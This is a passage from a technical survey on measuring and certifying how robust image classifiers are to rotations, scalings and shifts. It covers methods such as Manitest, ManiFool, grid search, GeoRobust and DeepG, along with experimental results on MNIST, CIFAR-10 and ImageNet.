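- (⟨∂I/∂θ, ∂I/∂a⟩, ⟨∂I/∂θ, ∂I/∂θ⟩)

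A small step that changes the scale by da and the angle by dθ has squared length G_aa · da² + 2 · G_aθ · da · dθ + G_θθ · dθ². The middle term is positive when both changes shift the same pixel values in the same direction and negative when they partly cancel.

For the upright bar, G_aa is about 530 for a slight enlargement and G_θθ is about 1,330. Enlarging the bar by 1% therefore has a length of 0.23, the same as rotating it by 0.36 degrees. Shifting it sideways by a tenth of a pixel has the same length as rotating it by about 1 degree. These equivalences differ for other images. Kanbak (2017) notes in *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations* that a disc centred in the image looks the same after any rotation. All rotations of the disc therefore have length zero.

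### Searching outward from the original

The Manitest program uses an algorithm called fast marching to find the nearest transformation that changes the network's answer. Fast marching explores a grid of parameter values in order of increasing distance, so the program doesn't have to measure the distance to every transformation.

1. The program lays a grid over the parameters, for instance with angles along one side and scales along the other. It sets the distance of the identity to 0 and all other distances to infinity, and marks every grid point as open.
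2. It picks the open point with the smallest distance and closes it. This distance is now final.
3. It transforms the image with the parameters of this point and runs the classifier. If the answer differs from the original one, the program divides the distance by the norm of the image, returns the result and stops.
4. Otherwise it updates the open neighbours of the point. Each neighbour keeps its old distance unless a path through the newly closed point is shorter.
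5. It returns to step 2.

Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest routes in a road network has almost the same steps, but its paths must follow the edges of the grid. A diagonal movement would become a staircase and appear too long. Fast marching also considers paths that cross the line between two closed neighbours at any point. If U is the distance found so far, p and q are the closed neighbours and r is the open point, it looks for the t between 0 and 1 that minimises

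t · U(p) + (1 − t) · U(q) + ‖t · p + (1 − t) · q − r‖

where the metric matrix at r determines the length in the last term. The minimum follows from a quadratic equation, so this step is cheap.

Because the program visits points in order of distance, the first harmful point it reaches is the nearest one on the grid, provided the computed distances are correct. Visiting N points takes time proportional to N log N, not counting the time to run the classifier. But N grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In one of Kanbak's examples, reaching a target three grid steps away takes at least 3 iterations with one parameter, 9 with two and 27 with three. Fawzi and Frossard consider this acceptable for up to about six parameters.

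The spacing of the grid is another source of error. The grid had steps of half a pixel for shifts, 0.1 for scale and π/20 radians (9 degrees) for rotation. A network that fails only between 10 and 17 degrees would pass at both neighbouring grid angles, 9 and 18 degrees.

A finer grid removes this error, but not necessarily the other. The computed distances are guaranteed to approach the true ones only if the metric is isotropic, which means that a step of a given size in the parameters has the same length in every direction. The bar's metric is far from isotropic. Moving the bar sideways by a pixel has length 6.3, but moving it up by a pixel has length only 2, because only the pixels at its two ends change. Fawzi and Frossard acknowledge that their metrics exceed the theoretical limit for guaranteed consistency, but they report accurate estimates in practice, since the metric is usually not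 far from isotropic near the identity. Other algorithms can handle anisotropic metrics, but they take more computation.

### Scores by classifier, depth and training data

Fawzi and Frossard compared four classifiers on MNIST. Two were support vector machines (SVMs), one with a flat boundary between classes and one with a curved boundary, produced by an RBF kernel. The third was a convolutional network with two hidden layers. The fourth used a scattering transform, a fixed set of filters designed so that their output changes little when the input is slightly deformed.

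| Classifier | Test error (%) | Shifts | Scaling and rotation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| RBF SVM | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Convolutional network | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Scattering transform | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The scores in the last column are the lowest because searching over more transformations can only reduce the distance to the nearest failure. Accuracy alone does not determine the ranking, since the convolutional network and the scattering classifier make almost the same number of errors, but the scattering classifier tolerates clearly longer shifts.

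Training data can matter as much as the type of classifier. Fawzi and Frossard added randomly transformed digits to the training set, with shifts of up to 3 pixels, scale factors between 0.7 and 1.3 and rotations of up to 0.2 radians. The RBF SVM's score rose by around 50%. The SVM overtook the convolutional network, which had trained without the transformed digits, and came close to the scattering classifier.

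On CIFAR-10, the score rose with each added convolutional layer for all three groups of transformations. Networks with one, two and three layers had test errors of 35.6%, 25.0% and 22.7%, so the third layer reduced the error only slightly, but it raised the score strongly. The three-layer network was still fragile. For images with an average score or less, the original and the nearest misclassified copy were hard to tell apart by eye.

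### ManiFool

Fast marching is too slow for large networks and many parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) introduced ManiFool, which moves in one direction instead of searching in all of them. The method needs the network's gradient, which lists how fast an output changes with each pixel.

Take the lead of the current class over one rival class. Changing all pixels against the gradient of this lead reduces it fastest, but the result would be a noisy image and not a transformed copy. ManiFool therefore keeps only the part of the change that a small transformation can produce. Let J be the matrix whose columns are the pixel rates for each parameter, such as ∂I/∂a and ∂I/∂θ, and let ∇ be the gradient of the lead. Each round has four steps:

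1. Project the gradient: u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇. These columns span the tangent space, the flat space that touches the surface of transformed images at the current image. The matrix JᵀJ is the metric matrix G. If rotation is the only parameter, u is a single number, and its sign tells the program which way to turn.
2. Scale u to a step length that lowers the lead as much as possible, and add a fraction of the previous step. This momentum makes it less likely that the search gets stuck.
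3. Return to the surface. Adding the step directly to the pixel values would leave the set of transformed images, which is curved. The program instead converts u into an actual transformation, with a matrix exponential, and applies it.
4. Run the classifier. If the answer has changed, stop. If not, start the next round from the new image.

The program repeats the walk for the most probable rival classes and keeps the shortest result. It estimates the length by dividing the direct path to the final transformation into small pieces and adding the L2 distances between them.

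Like any attack, the walk gives only an upper estimate, in this case of Δ. It may find a distant failure when a closer one lies in the other direction. The direct path to a failure may also be longer than the shortest one. A small error lowers the estimate, because the straight segments used to measure a curved path are shorter than the curve. In a test with random shifts of MNIST images, Kanbak obtained lengths about 5% below those from fast marching, although the two were almost perfectly correlated.

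The search can also end without finding a transformation that changes the answer. Gradient searches over rotations and shifts often get stuck. Kanbak's early version of ManiFool changed the answer for only 60.7% of MNIST images using shifts alone, and for 96% using shifts, rotation and scaling together. The averages in the thesis leave out the images on which the search failed, so those for shifts are hard to interpret.

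The later version, with momentum, came close to Manitest on 1,000 MNIST images. Times are averages per image.

| Permitted transformations | ManiFool score | Time (s) | Manitest score | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 2.6 | 1.54 | 2.7 |
| Shifts and rotation | 1.40 | 3.6 | 1.33 | 23.9 |
| Shifts and scaling | 1.41 | 6.2 | 1.32 | 34.6 |
| All three | 1.26 | 3.1 | 1.25 | 29.5 |

ManiFool's scores are higher on average than Manitest's, which is expected if ManiFool sometimes misses the nearest failure. Its score for a single image can be lower, because it is not restricted to a grid and occasionally finds a failure between Manitest's grid points.

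The speed made it possible to measure networks trained on ImageNet, and Kanbak and colleagues computed scores for seven of them on 5,000 images. Within the ResNet and VGG families, deeper networks had higher scores. Across families, neither depth nor the number of parameters determined the ranking. ResNet-18 scored lower than VGG-16, which has fewer layers, and VGG-16 scored lower than ResNet-50, which has fewer parameters. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) later confirmed on ImageNet classifiers that larger networks are more robust to geometric changes, and that extra depth helps more than extra width. It searched for the worst transformation within a given range rather than the smallest harmful one.

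Kanbak and colleagues also used the score to compare training methods. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 had a score of 1.13 before one additional pass through the training images. A pass with images that ManiFool had transformed raised the score to 1.78, while random transformations of similar size raised it to 1.55 and unchanged images gave 1.10. The network trained on ManiFool's images also had an error rate more than 20% lower than before under random transformations of a fixed length, which suggests that it had become more resilient and not just harder for ManiFool to fool.

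*Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness* (Paschali, Simson and colleagues, 2019) used the score to compare three architectures on photographs of skin lesions and on mammograms. On skin lesions, InceptionV3 had the highest average score, 3.39, and ResNet18 the lowest, 2.13. On mammograms, ResNet18 had the highest, 1.51, and the other two had 1.24. A ranking from one collection of images may therefore not hold for another, so the ImageNet results may not carry over to other uses.

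### What the score hides

The score depends on the image as well as the network. Dimming the image has no effect, because multiplying all pixel values by one factor changes the path length and the norm equally. Swapping black and white changes the score because the norm of the image rises from √40 to √536, while moving the bar still changes the same number of pixels. If the padding is white too, a shift by one pixel scores 0.27 instead of 1. Two networks that both fail after 4 pixels, one tested on white bars and one on black bars, would score 4 and 1.1.

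The score also depends on the bar's thickness and the image's resolution. Widening the bar from 2 pixels to 8 halves the score of each shift. Storing the same picture at twice the resolution in each direction makes the score of the same movement about 1.4 times as high, because a sharp edge crosses twice as many pixels. Fawzi and Frossard found much lower scores on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST and concluded that invariance is harder to achieve on CIFAR-10. The barely visible changes in their examples support this, but part of the gap may arise because photographs have brighter backgrounds than handwritten digits. Comparing networks on the same images avoids this problem.

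A high score is not always good, because the score measures how large a transformation is needed to change the answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label has an infinite score. A classifier that reads digits perfectly must have a minimal angle below 180 degrees for a 6, since a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9.

Even for a fixed image, the smallest transformation that causes an error is a poor guide to how the network handles larger ones. A network that errs only between 12 and 13 degrees of rotation has the same minimal angle as one that errs at every angle above 12 degrees. A third network that errs from 15 degrees onward scores better than both, although it fails at far more angles than the first.

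Such gaps occur in practice. When Alcorn and colleagues mapped Inception-v3's answers over two axes of rotation, its ability to recognise a fire truck varied radically as the truck turned. Fawzi and Frossard drew a similar map for a handwritten 4, with rotation on one axis and scale on the other. The region where the convolutional network answered correctly was long along the scale axis and narrow along the rotation axis. The network's invariance score measures only the distance to the nearest point on the edge of that region.

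## Accuracy under the worst rotation or scaling in a range

Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly everywhere in a fixed region of such a map. The region is usually a box with one side per parameter, for example angles from −30 to 30 degrees and zoom factors from 0.9 to 1.1. If B is the box, x₁, …, x_n are the test images and y_i is the correct class of x_i, then

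A(B) = (number of images x_i with f(g_{x_i}(κ)) = y_i for every κ in B) / n

When rotation is the only parameter, worst-case accuracy at ±θ is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose minimal angle exceeds θ. Computing it for several values of θ shows the distribution of minimal angles, not just their average. The measure also accounts for the correct class, so a classifier that gives every digit the same label scores only about 10%. A box of allowed rotations and scalings requires a choice of limits for each parameter, but no conversion between degrees and zoom factors.

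Worst-case accuracy shares one weakness with the minimal angle, which is that an image counts as a failure whether the network errs at a single angle or at most of them. Average accuracy under random transformations distinguishes these two cases, but it can be high even when almost every image has some transformation that causes an error.

### Grids, random tries and gradients

A range of rotations and scalings contains infinitely many transformations, so most methods search for one harmful transformation per image and stop after a fixed amount of computation. These attacks can miss failures, so the accuracy they measure is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of images for which there is a proof that the network classifies them correctly under every transformation in the range.

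Grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced parameter values. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles and 5 shifts in each of two directions, or 775 combinations per image. The angles were 2 degrees apart, and the shifts on MNIST were 1.5 pixels apart. Grid search is practical with three parameters, but 31 values for each of four parameters would require more than 900,000 runs of the network per image.

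A method called worst-of-k requires less computation. It draws k random transformations from the range and keeps the one on which the network performs worst. If the network misclassifies the input under a fraction q of the transformations in the range, k draws include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. Ten draws find a failure 89% of the time when q is 20%, but less than 10% of the time when q is 1%.

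Gradient ascent starts from a random transformation and repeatedly adjusts the angle and shifts in the direction that most increases the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. This is possible because bilinear interpolation makes the pixel values change gradually with the angle and shifts. Gradient ascent needs access to the network's weights, whereas grid search and worst-of-k need only its outputs.

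### Listing every distinct image

A finite list of angles can cover a whole range exactly if the program that rotates the image fills each new pixel with the value of the nearest old pixel instead of a weighted average. A tiny change in the angle then usually leaves the rotated image unchanged, because the image changes only when a pixel's position crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns of the grid.

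When an image of 3 by 3 pixels rotates, the pixel to the right of the centre moves to a corner position at 30 degrees and to the position above the centre at 60 degrees. A corner pixel changes position at 24.3 and 65.7 degrees. These four angles divide the range from 0 to 90 degrees into five intervals, and the image stays the same within each one. Testing one angle per interval therefore covers every rotation in the range.

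*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced VeriVis, a tool built on this idea. It calculates the angles at which any pixel changes position and runs the network once for each distinct image. For rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has up to 95,496 distinct versions. For zoom factors between 0.99 and 1.01, the number is 244,036, because VeriVis scales width and height separately. Checking one image on VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier, took about 12 minutes for rotation and 30 minutes for scaling.

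Even these narrow ranges contained failures, which Pei and colleagues defined as any change from the network's original answer. Rotation changed Inception-v3's answer on an average of 45,643 of at most 225,552 versions of each image. Scaling changed ResNet-50's answer on an average of 47,312 of at most 244,036. But each average covers only ten images, and two that failed at almost every scaling could alone produce the ResNet-50 figure. The averages therefore don't show how many images had no failures, which is what worst-case accuracy measures.

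The list is exact only for nearest-pixel rounding. With bilinear interpolation, the pixel values also change between the listed angles, so a network can classify the image correctly at every listed angle and still misclassify it at an angle in between.

### Searching with a limit on the slope

A different way to close the gaps between tested angles is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. Let ℓ(θ) be the lead of the correct class, meaning its score minus the highest other score, when the image is rotated by θ. A Lipschitz constant K for ℓ is an upper limit on the change in the lead per degree. Between two tested angles a and b, the lead can then never fall below

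(ℓ(a) + ℓ(b))/2 − K · (b − a)/2

Suppose the lead is 3 at 0 degrees and 2 at 10 degrees, and K is 0.6 per degree. The formula gives −0.5, so the network might fail somewhere in between. The lead could fall that low only at 5.83 degrees, where a line falling from the left at the maximum slope meets one falling from the right, so the program runs the network there. If the lead turns out to be 1.8, the formula gives 0.65 for the intervals on either side, and this one additional run shows that no angle between 0 and 10 degrees can change the network's answer.

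In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) use this method in a tool called DeepGO, which always tests the lowest remaining point of the saw-toothed lower limit. Its running time depends on how many quantities vary, not on the size of the network. This would suit rotation and scaling well, but their image experiments varied patches of eight pixels in small MNIST digits instead.

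The guarantee holds only if K is large enough. Finding the smallest valid K for a network is computationally intractable in general, so Ruan and colleagues multiply the steepest slope observed so far by a factor above 1. In the example, the slope between 0 and 10 degrees is 0.1. With a factor of 1.5, the program would use K = 0.15, calculate a lowest possible lead of 1.75 and declare the interval safe, even though a true K of 0.6 allows a failure. The estimate improves as the program tests more angles, but a program that stops early can miss a narrow dip in the lead.

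GeoRobust, the tool from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks*, handles rotation, shifts and scaling together and chooses where to search without knowing K:

1. It tests the centre of the parameter box, which is the untransformed image.
2. It cuts the box into thirds along its longest sides and tests the centres of the new, smaller boxes.
3. It selects the boxes that could contain the lowest lead for at least one value of K, and cuts those next.
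4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds or network runs.

A box with a half-width of 3 and a lead of 2 at its centre could have a lead as low as 2 − 3K. A second box with a half-width of 1 and a central lead of 1 could go as low as 1 − K. The first is more promising if K is above 0.5 and the second if K is below 0.5, so both qualify. A third box with a half-width of 1 and a central lead of 1.5 is never the most promising, because 1.5 − K is always higher than 1 − K. The tool also keeps some runners-up, because a graphics processor can test many images at once in little extra time.

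GeoRobust counts an image as verified if an estimated lower limit on the lead is positive. This is not a proof. The estimate uses the steepest slope between tested points, which may be lower than the true maximum slope. It also covers only the box around the worst transformation found so far, and a larger box elsewhere may contain a worse one. The "verified" accuracy may therefore exceed the true worst-case accuracy.

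GeoRobust works well as a search for failures. For a ResNet-50 with 74% accuracy on unchanged ImageNet pictures, GeoRobust and a large grid search both reduced accuracy to 46% with rotations of up to 20 degrees, zoom factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels. Random tries reduced accuracy to 49%. GeoRobust took only a few seconds per image.

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) applies GeoRobust to another task, estimating an object's position and orientation from an image. The method searches for the transformation that causes the largest position error rather than using gradient attacks, which fail on geometric transformations.

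### What small rotations and shifts do to accuracy

Engstrom and colleagues ran the best-known tests of worst-case accuracy. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image size (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 pixels for ImageNet), but no scaling. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
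| Unchanged images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Grid, rotations only | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Grid, both | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The measured worst-case accuracy depends heavily on the search method. The CIFAR-10 network keeps two thirds of its accuracy under gradient ascent but almost none under grid search. Using 200 gradient steps reduces its accuracy slightly less than applying a single random transformation. The grid tests only some of the transformations in the range, so the true worst-case accuracies may be even lower.

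Rotations and shifts reduce accuracy much more together than separately. On MNIST, shifts alone reduce it by 9.5 percentage points and rotations alone by 28.3. If every vulnerable image failed under a shift alone or a rotation alone, accuracy under the combination would be at least 61%. It is 26%, so at least 35% of the test images are misclassified only when rotated and shifted together, and testing each transformation separately would miss these failures.

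The worst-of-10 results also show that some images fail under many transformations and others under very few. The CIFAR-10 network has 60.9% accuracy under one random transformation and 20.1% under the worst of ten. If every image were equally vulnerable, accuracy under the worst of ten independent transformations would be only 0.609¹⁰, or 0.7%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images have only a small number of harmful transformations, but on MNIST about 10% of the correctly classified digits fail at a fifth or more of the grid points.

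### Why gradient ascent fails here

Gradient ascent is the standard attack for small pixel changes, where it reliably finds inputs close to the worst case, but it does poorly with rotations and shifts. To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of several images against rotation and sideways shift. The plots contain many separate peaks, most of them low. Gradient ascent stops at the nearest peak, even if the network still classifies the image correctly there. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient barely guides the search.

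With pixel changes, different peaks tend to reach similar heights, so it matters little which one the search finds. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that peaks are such an obstacle when searching over rotations and shifts because these have few parameters. They raise the same concern about ManiFool, which also follows gradients, and note that nobody knows how close its results on large networks are to those of an exhaustive search.

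For 50 random ImageNet pictures, Engstrom and colleagues marked every rotation on their grid that fooled the network. The harmful angles do not form one continuous range, so testing only the largest permitted angle, or a handful of angles, gives little information about the rest.

Keeping the whole picture in the frame helps little. With the larger black canvas mentioned earlier, accuracy under the grid search was 6.6% on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than without the canvas, and 15.4% on ImageNet, about half the figure in the table.

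### Training against the worst transformation

Including rotated and shifted images in the training data is the obvious remedy. Engstrom and colleagues compared random transformations with a stricter method that draws ten transformations of each training image and trains only on the one with the highest loss. The stricter method makes training take about six times as long. The table gives accuracy after the full grid search, in per cent.

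| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| Worst of 10 | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |

Training on random transformations nearly solved the problem on MNIST but hardly helped on ImageNet, where it also reduced accuracy on unchanged pictures from 76% to 66%. Worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet by 21 points without changing ordinary accuracy. Training with a somewhat larger range than the test, up to 40 degrees, gained one or two points on CIFAR-10 and lost a few on ImageNet.

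Engstrom and colleagues also had the network classify several randomly transformed copies of each test image and took the most common answer. Together with worst-of-10 training, this voting raised accuracy under the grid search to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Without that training, voting lowered the standard MNIST network's worst-case accuracy from 26% to 19%.

Rotation-equivariant networks are designed so that their internal features rotate with the input image. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested several of them with rotation and shift attacks. On CIFAR-10, an equivariant ResNet was far less vulnerable than an ordinary one and also made fewer errors on unchanged images (6.1% against 8.9%). But on MNIST, another equivariant design, the H-Net, did worse than an ordinary convolutional network under rotation attacks, so the robustness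 of an equivariant network still has to be measured.

### Scaling and larger models

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* provides the main worst-case figures that include scaling. On one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist such transformations, scaling by up to 30% was about as harmful as rotating by up to 30 degrees. A grid search over zoom factors from 0.7 to 1.3 reduced accuracy to 63.4%, and one over the rotations reduced it to 66.4%.

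The same work tested 18 ImageNet classifiers with GeoRobust, using the combined ranges given above for ResNet-50. They include vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them with the attention mechanism known from language models. A selection:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Unchanged images (%) | Worst transformation found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4 | 10.6 |
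| ResNet-50 | 26 | 78.4 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 79.4 | 53.8 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 86 | 81.4 | 41.2 |
| Large vision transformer | 300 | 83.4 | 49.2 |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2 | 34.6 |
| BEiT | 65 | 83.8 | 56.4 |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6 | 65.6 |

Large BEiT, a transformer, was the most accurate, but the ordinary vision transformer was less accurate than a ResNet-50 with less than a third as many parameters. The larger version did better within both the vision transformer and BEiT families, but size alone does not predict the ranking. Accuracy on unchanged images predicts it even less well. Swin and ResNet-50 differ by less than 2 points on unchanged images and by almost 20 under the worst transformation.

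All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the networks that Engstrom and colleagues tested are even older. The scores therefore show how much ordinary and worst-case accuracy can differ, but not how well current vision models handle rotation and scaling.

### Whether resistance to pixel changes carries over

A perturbation bound would be a useful substitute for a geometric measure if networks that resist small pixel changes also resisted rotation. Three groups have tested this with networks trained on adversarial pixel changes within an L-infinity limit. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used the same rotation and shift ranges as Engstrom and colleagues. Rowe and colleagues used a coarser grid of 300 points. The table gives percentage accuracy under the worst rotation and shift found. The two approximate figures are derived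 from averages that Tramèr and Boneh published.

| Study | Images | Standard training | Training against pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | MNIST | 26.0 | 1.2 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | MNIST | 0.0 | about 0.2 |
| Rowe and colleagues | MNIST | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | about 9 |
| Rowe and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 25.9 | 15.5 to 18.5 |

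In every experiment in these three studies, networks trained against pixel changes scored far below networks trained on rotations and shifts, which scored above 90% on MNIST and around 70% to 80% on CIFAR-10. The studies' results differ on whether training against pixel changes helps a little or does harm.

The studies disagree on MNIST mostly because their standard networks started at different accuracies. In two of the studies, the standard network's accuracy was already near zero, so it could hardly fall further. The network that Engstrom and colleagues used ends by averaging each feature over the whole image, which discards much of the information about position and probably explains why it started at 26%. Training it against pixel changes reduced its accuracy under shifts alone from 89.8% to 34.1%, but made almost no difference under rotations alone (72.0% against 71.0%). The drop from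 26% to 1.2% is therefore not evidence that resistance to pixel changes harms resistance to rotation.

The conflict on CIFAR-10 is harder to resolve. Engstrom and colleagues found a gain only when rotations and shifts were combined. For each transformation separately, the network trained against pixel changes scored lower than the standard one, at 59.0% versus 66.2% for shifts and 21.0% versus 24.7% for rotations. But it also classified fewer of the unchanged images correctly (80.2% versus 92.6%), and as a share of the images that each network got right to begin with, the two did about equally well on either transformation. Rowe and colleagues found a clear loss, but they used a different training method, called TRADES, and their standard network was far more resilient than those in the other two studies. Whether training against pixel changes helps or hurts seems to depend on such details.

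In *Can We Have It All?*, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found that robustness to spatial transformations falls steadily as the pixel changes used in training get larger. They measured average performance under random transformations, and Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern on that measure. Under a random rotation and shift, their networks trained against pixel changes scored 88.0% on MNIST and 58.3% on CIFAR-10, while their standard networks scored 94.2% and 60.9%. The CIFAR-10 difference is small, considering how much the training had already lowered accuracy on unchanged images.

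In GeoRobust's only comparison that includes scaling, an adversarially trained Inception-v3 was 30.6% accurate under the worst transformation found, compared with 28.2% for the standard version. It was also 1.4 points more accurate on unchanged images, so the training made little difference to robustness.

### A model in which the two kinds of resilience conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that the two kinds of resilience can be mutually exclusive in a simple artificial task. A network must guess a label y, either 1 or −1, from a grid of pixels. One pixel has a value close to y. Each of the d other pixels is mostly noise, but its average is shifted slightly towards y, by an amount η proportional to 1/√d. The sum of these d pixels predicts the label quite well, because the noise largely cancels out.

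An attacker who may change every pixel by 2η can reverse the correlation of all the weak pixels with the label at once, so a classifier that adds them up fails. To resist this attack, a classifier must rely on the strong pixel. But an attacker who may shift the image can move the strong pixel to one of N positions, where it is hard to tell from the noise. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, N is 49. A classifier can resist the shifts by ignoring all N positions, but then it has only the weak pixels left. Tramèr and Boneh show that the average error under the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so for large N no classifier does much better than guessing on average across the two attacks.

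Unlike the weak pixels of this task, which can be shuffled without changing anything, the pixels of a photograph form shapes that a network can recognise in many positions. Tramèr and Boneh warn that such simple tasks do not necessarily show what is inevitable in practice. In their experiments, networks trained to resist both attacks lost some accuracy compared with specialised networks, but much less than the artificial task suggests. They trained one MNIST network on whichever attack was worse for each image. It classified 83.8% of the test images correctly under both attacks, while separate specialised networks reached 91.4% against pixel changes and 94.6% against rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10 the joint network reached 65.7%, compared with 71.0% and 82.6% for the specialised networks.

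Making a classifier invariant to shifts can also make it less robust to small changes in pixel values. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, consider classifiers whose answer stays the same when the image shifts and wraps around at the border. If such a classifier is linear, it must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the image's total brightness. The white-bar detector that added up all pixel values was a classifier of this kind, and a tiny change in brightness could fool it. Singla and colleagues extend the argument to some simple cases of very wide neural networks.

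### Rotation and pixel changes together

A network that resists pixel changes and resists rotations and shifts can still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by splitting the attacker's budget, for example allowing half of the permitted rotation and shift range together with half of the permitted pixel change. Under these combined attacks, the accuracy of their jointly trained networks fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

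Rowe and colleagues consider a divided budget too restrictive, since a real attacker has no reason to rotate an image less after changing some of its pixels. They therefore allowed the full range of both. A CIFAR-10 network trained on the worse of the two attacks kept 49.9% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one attack, but only 14.3% when the attacker could use both. Another network, trained on a random mixture of pixel changes, rotations with shifts, and combinations of all of them, kept 35.3%.

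Engstrom and colleagues reported that combined attacks reduce accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects. This fits the network trained on the mixture fairly well. Pixel changes alone lower its accuracy by 34.2 points and rotations with shifts by 7.6, which predicts 41.8% accuracy under both, compared with the measured 35.3%. For the network that never saw combinations in training, the same calculation predicts 43.3%, three times the measured 14.3%. Separate scores for pixel changes and for rotation can therefore greatly overstate a network's resilience when both occur at once, as when a tilted camera also has a noisy sensor. Sensor noise, however, is rarely as harmful as pixel changes chosen by an attacker.

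## Proving that no transformation in a range changes the answer

Ruling out harmful rotations requires a proof that covers the whole range of angles. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof. If it equals the accuracy that remains after a search for harmful rotations, both equal the worst-case accuracy.

A deterministic proof has no probability of error and covers one image at a time. A program first encloses all transformed copies of the image in a region with flat sides, because neural network verifiers cannot handle the curved set of copies. For each wrong class, the verifier then calculates a lower limit on the correct class's lead over that class anywhere in the region. If every limit is positive, the answer is the same throughout the region and therefore for every transformed copy. A negative limit is inconclusive, because the region also contains images that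 are not transformed copies.

### One interval per pixel

The simplest region lets each pixel take any value between a lowest and a highest value. The verifier passes these intervals through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, it computes an interval for the weighted sum of the inputs. The midpoint of this interval is the sum of the incoming midpoints times the weights, and its half-width is the sum of the incoming half-widths times the absolute values of the weights. The verifier then applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval.

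The white bar shows how much this loses. If the bar moves right by d pixels, where d is between 0 and 1, the 20 pixels in its left column fade from 1 to 1 − d, the 20 pixels just beyond its right edge brighten from 0 to d, and the 20 pixels in between stay white. The detector that adds up all pixel values and outputs "bar" at 39.9 or more always gets 40, so no such shift can change its answer. But one interval per pixel allows each of the 40 changing pixels to have any value between 0 and 1, so the total can be anything from 20 to 60. A total of 20 would require both groups of changing pixels to be black at once, which no shift produces.

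Splitting the range of shifts into K equal parts and treating each part separately helps, because the changing pixels then vary by only 1/K within a part and the lowest possible total rises to 40 − 20/K. With 200 parts this total is 39.9, and the 200 small proofs together cover every shift. The number of proofs rises quickly with the number of parameters. Splitting two parameters into 200 parts each already takes 40,000 proofs.

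Interval arithmetic loosens the bounds further. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 3 by 3 pixel image that is enlarged or shrunk by up to 2%, with black padding. A corner pixel with the value 0.55 can only take values between 0.53 and 0.55, but interval arithmetic gives 0.53 to 0.57. This is because it combines the largest possible weight of the original corner pixel with the largest weights of its neighbours, although no single zoom factor produces them all.

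### DeepG

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the intervals with linear limits. Their tool, DeepG, gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit that are linear in the transformation parameter κ. In the example of the bar, all pixels depend on the same d, a connection that intervals discard. Because 1 − d and d are already linear, a verifier that keeps track of d can add up 20(1 − d) + 20 + 20d = 40 and finish the proof without splitting.

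Under rotation, pixel values follow curves, and DeepG has to find lines that never cross them. Balunović and colleagues illustrate this with one pixel in a handwritten digit and angles φ from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees). The lower line takes three steps:

1. Fit a line to samples. At the angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program finds the line that stays at or below all five points and is as close to them as possible on average. The result is 1.07 − 0.90φ, which touches the first and the last point. This line is not yet a valid lower limit. At φ = 0 it gives 1.07, and no pixel can be brighter than 1.
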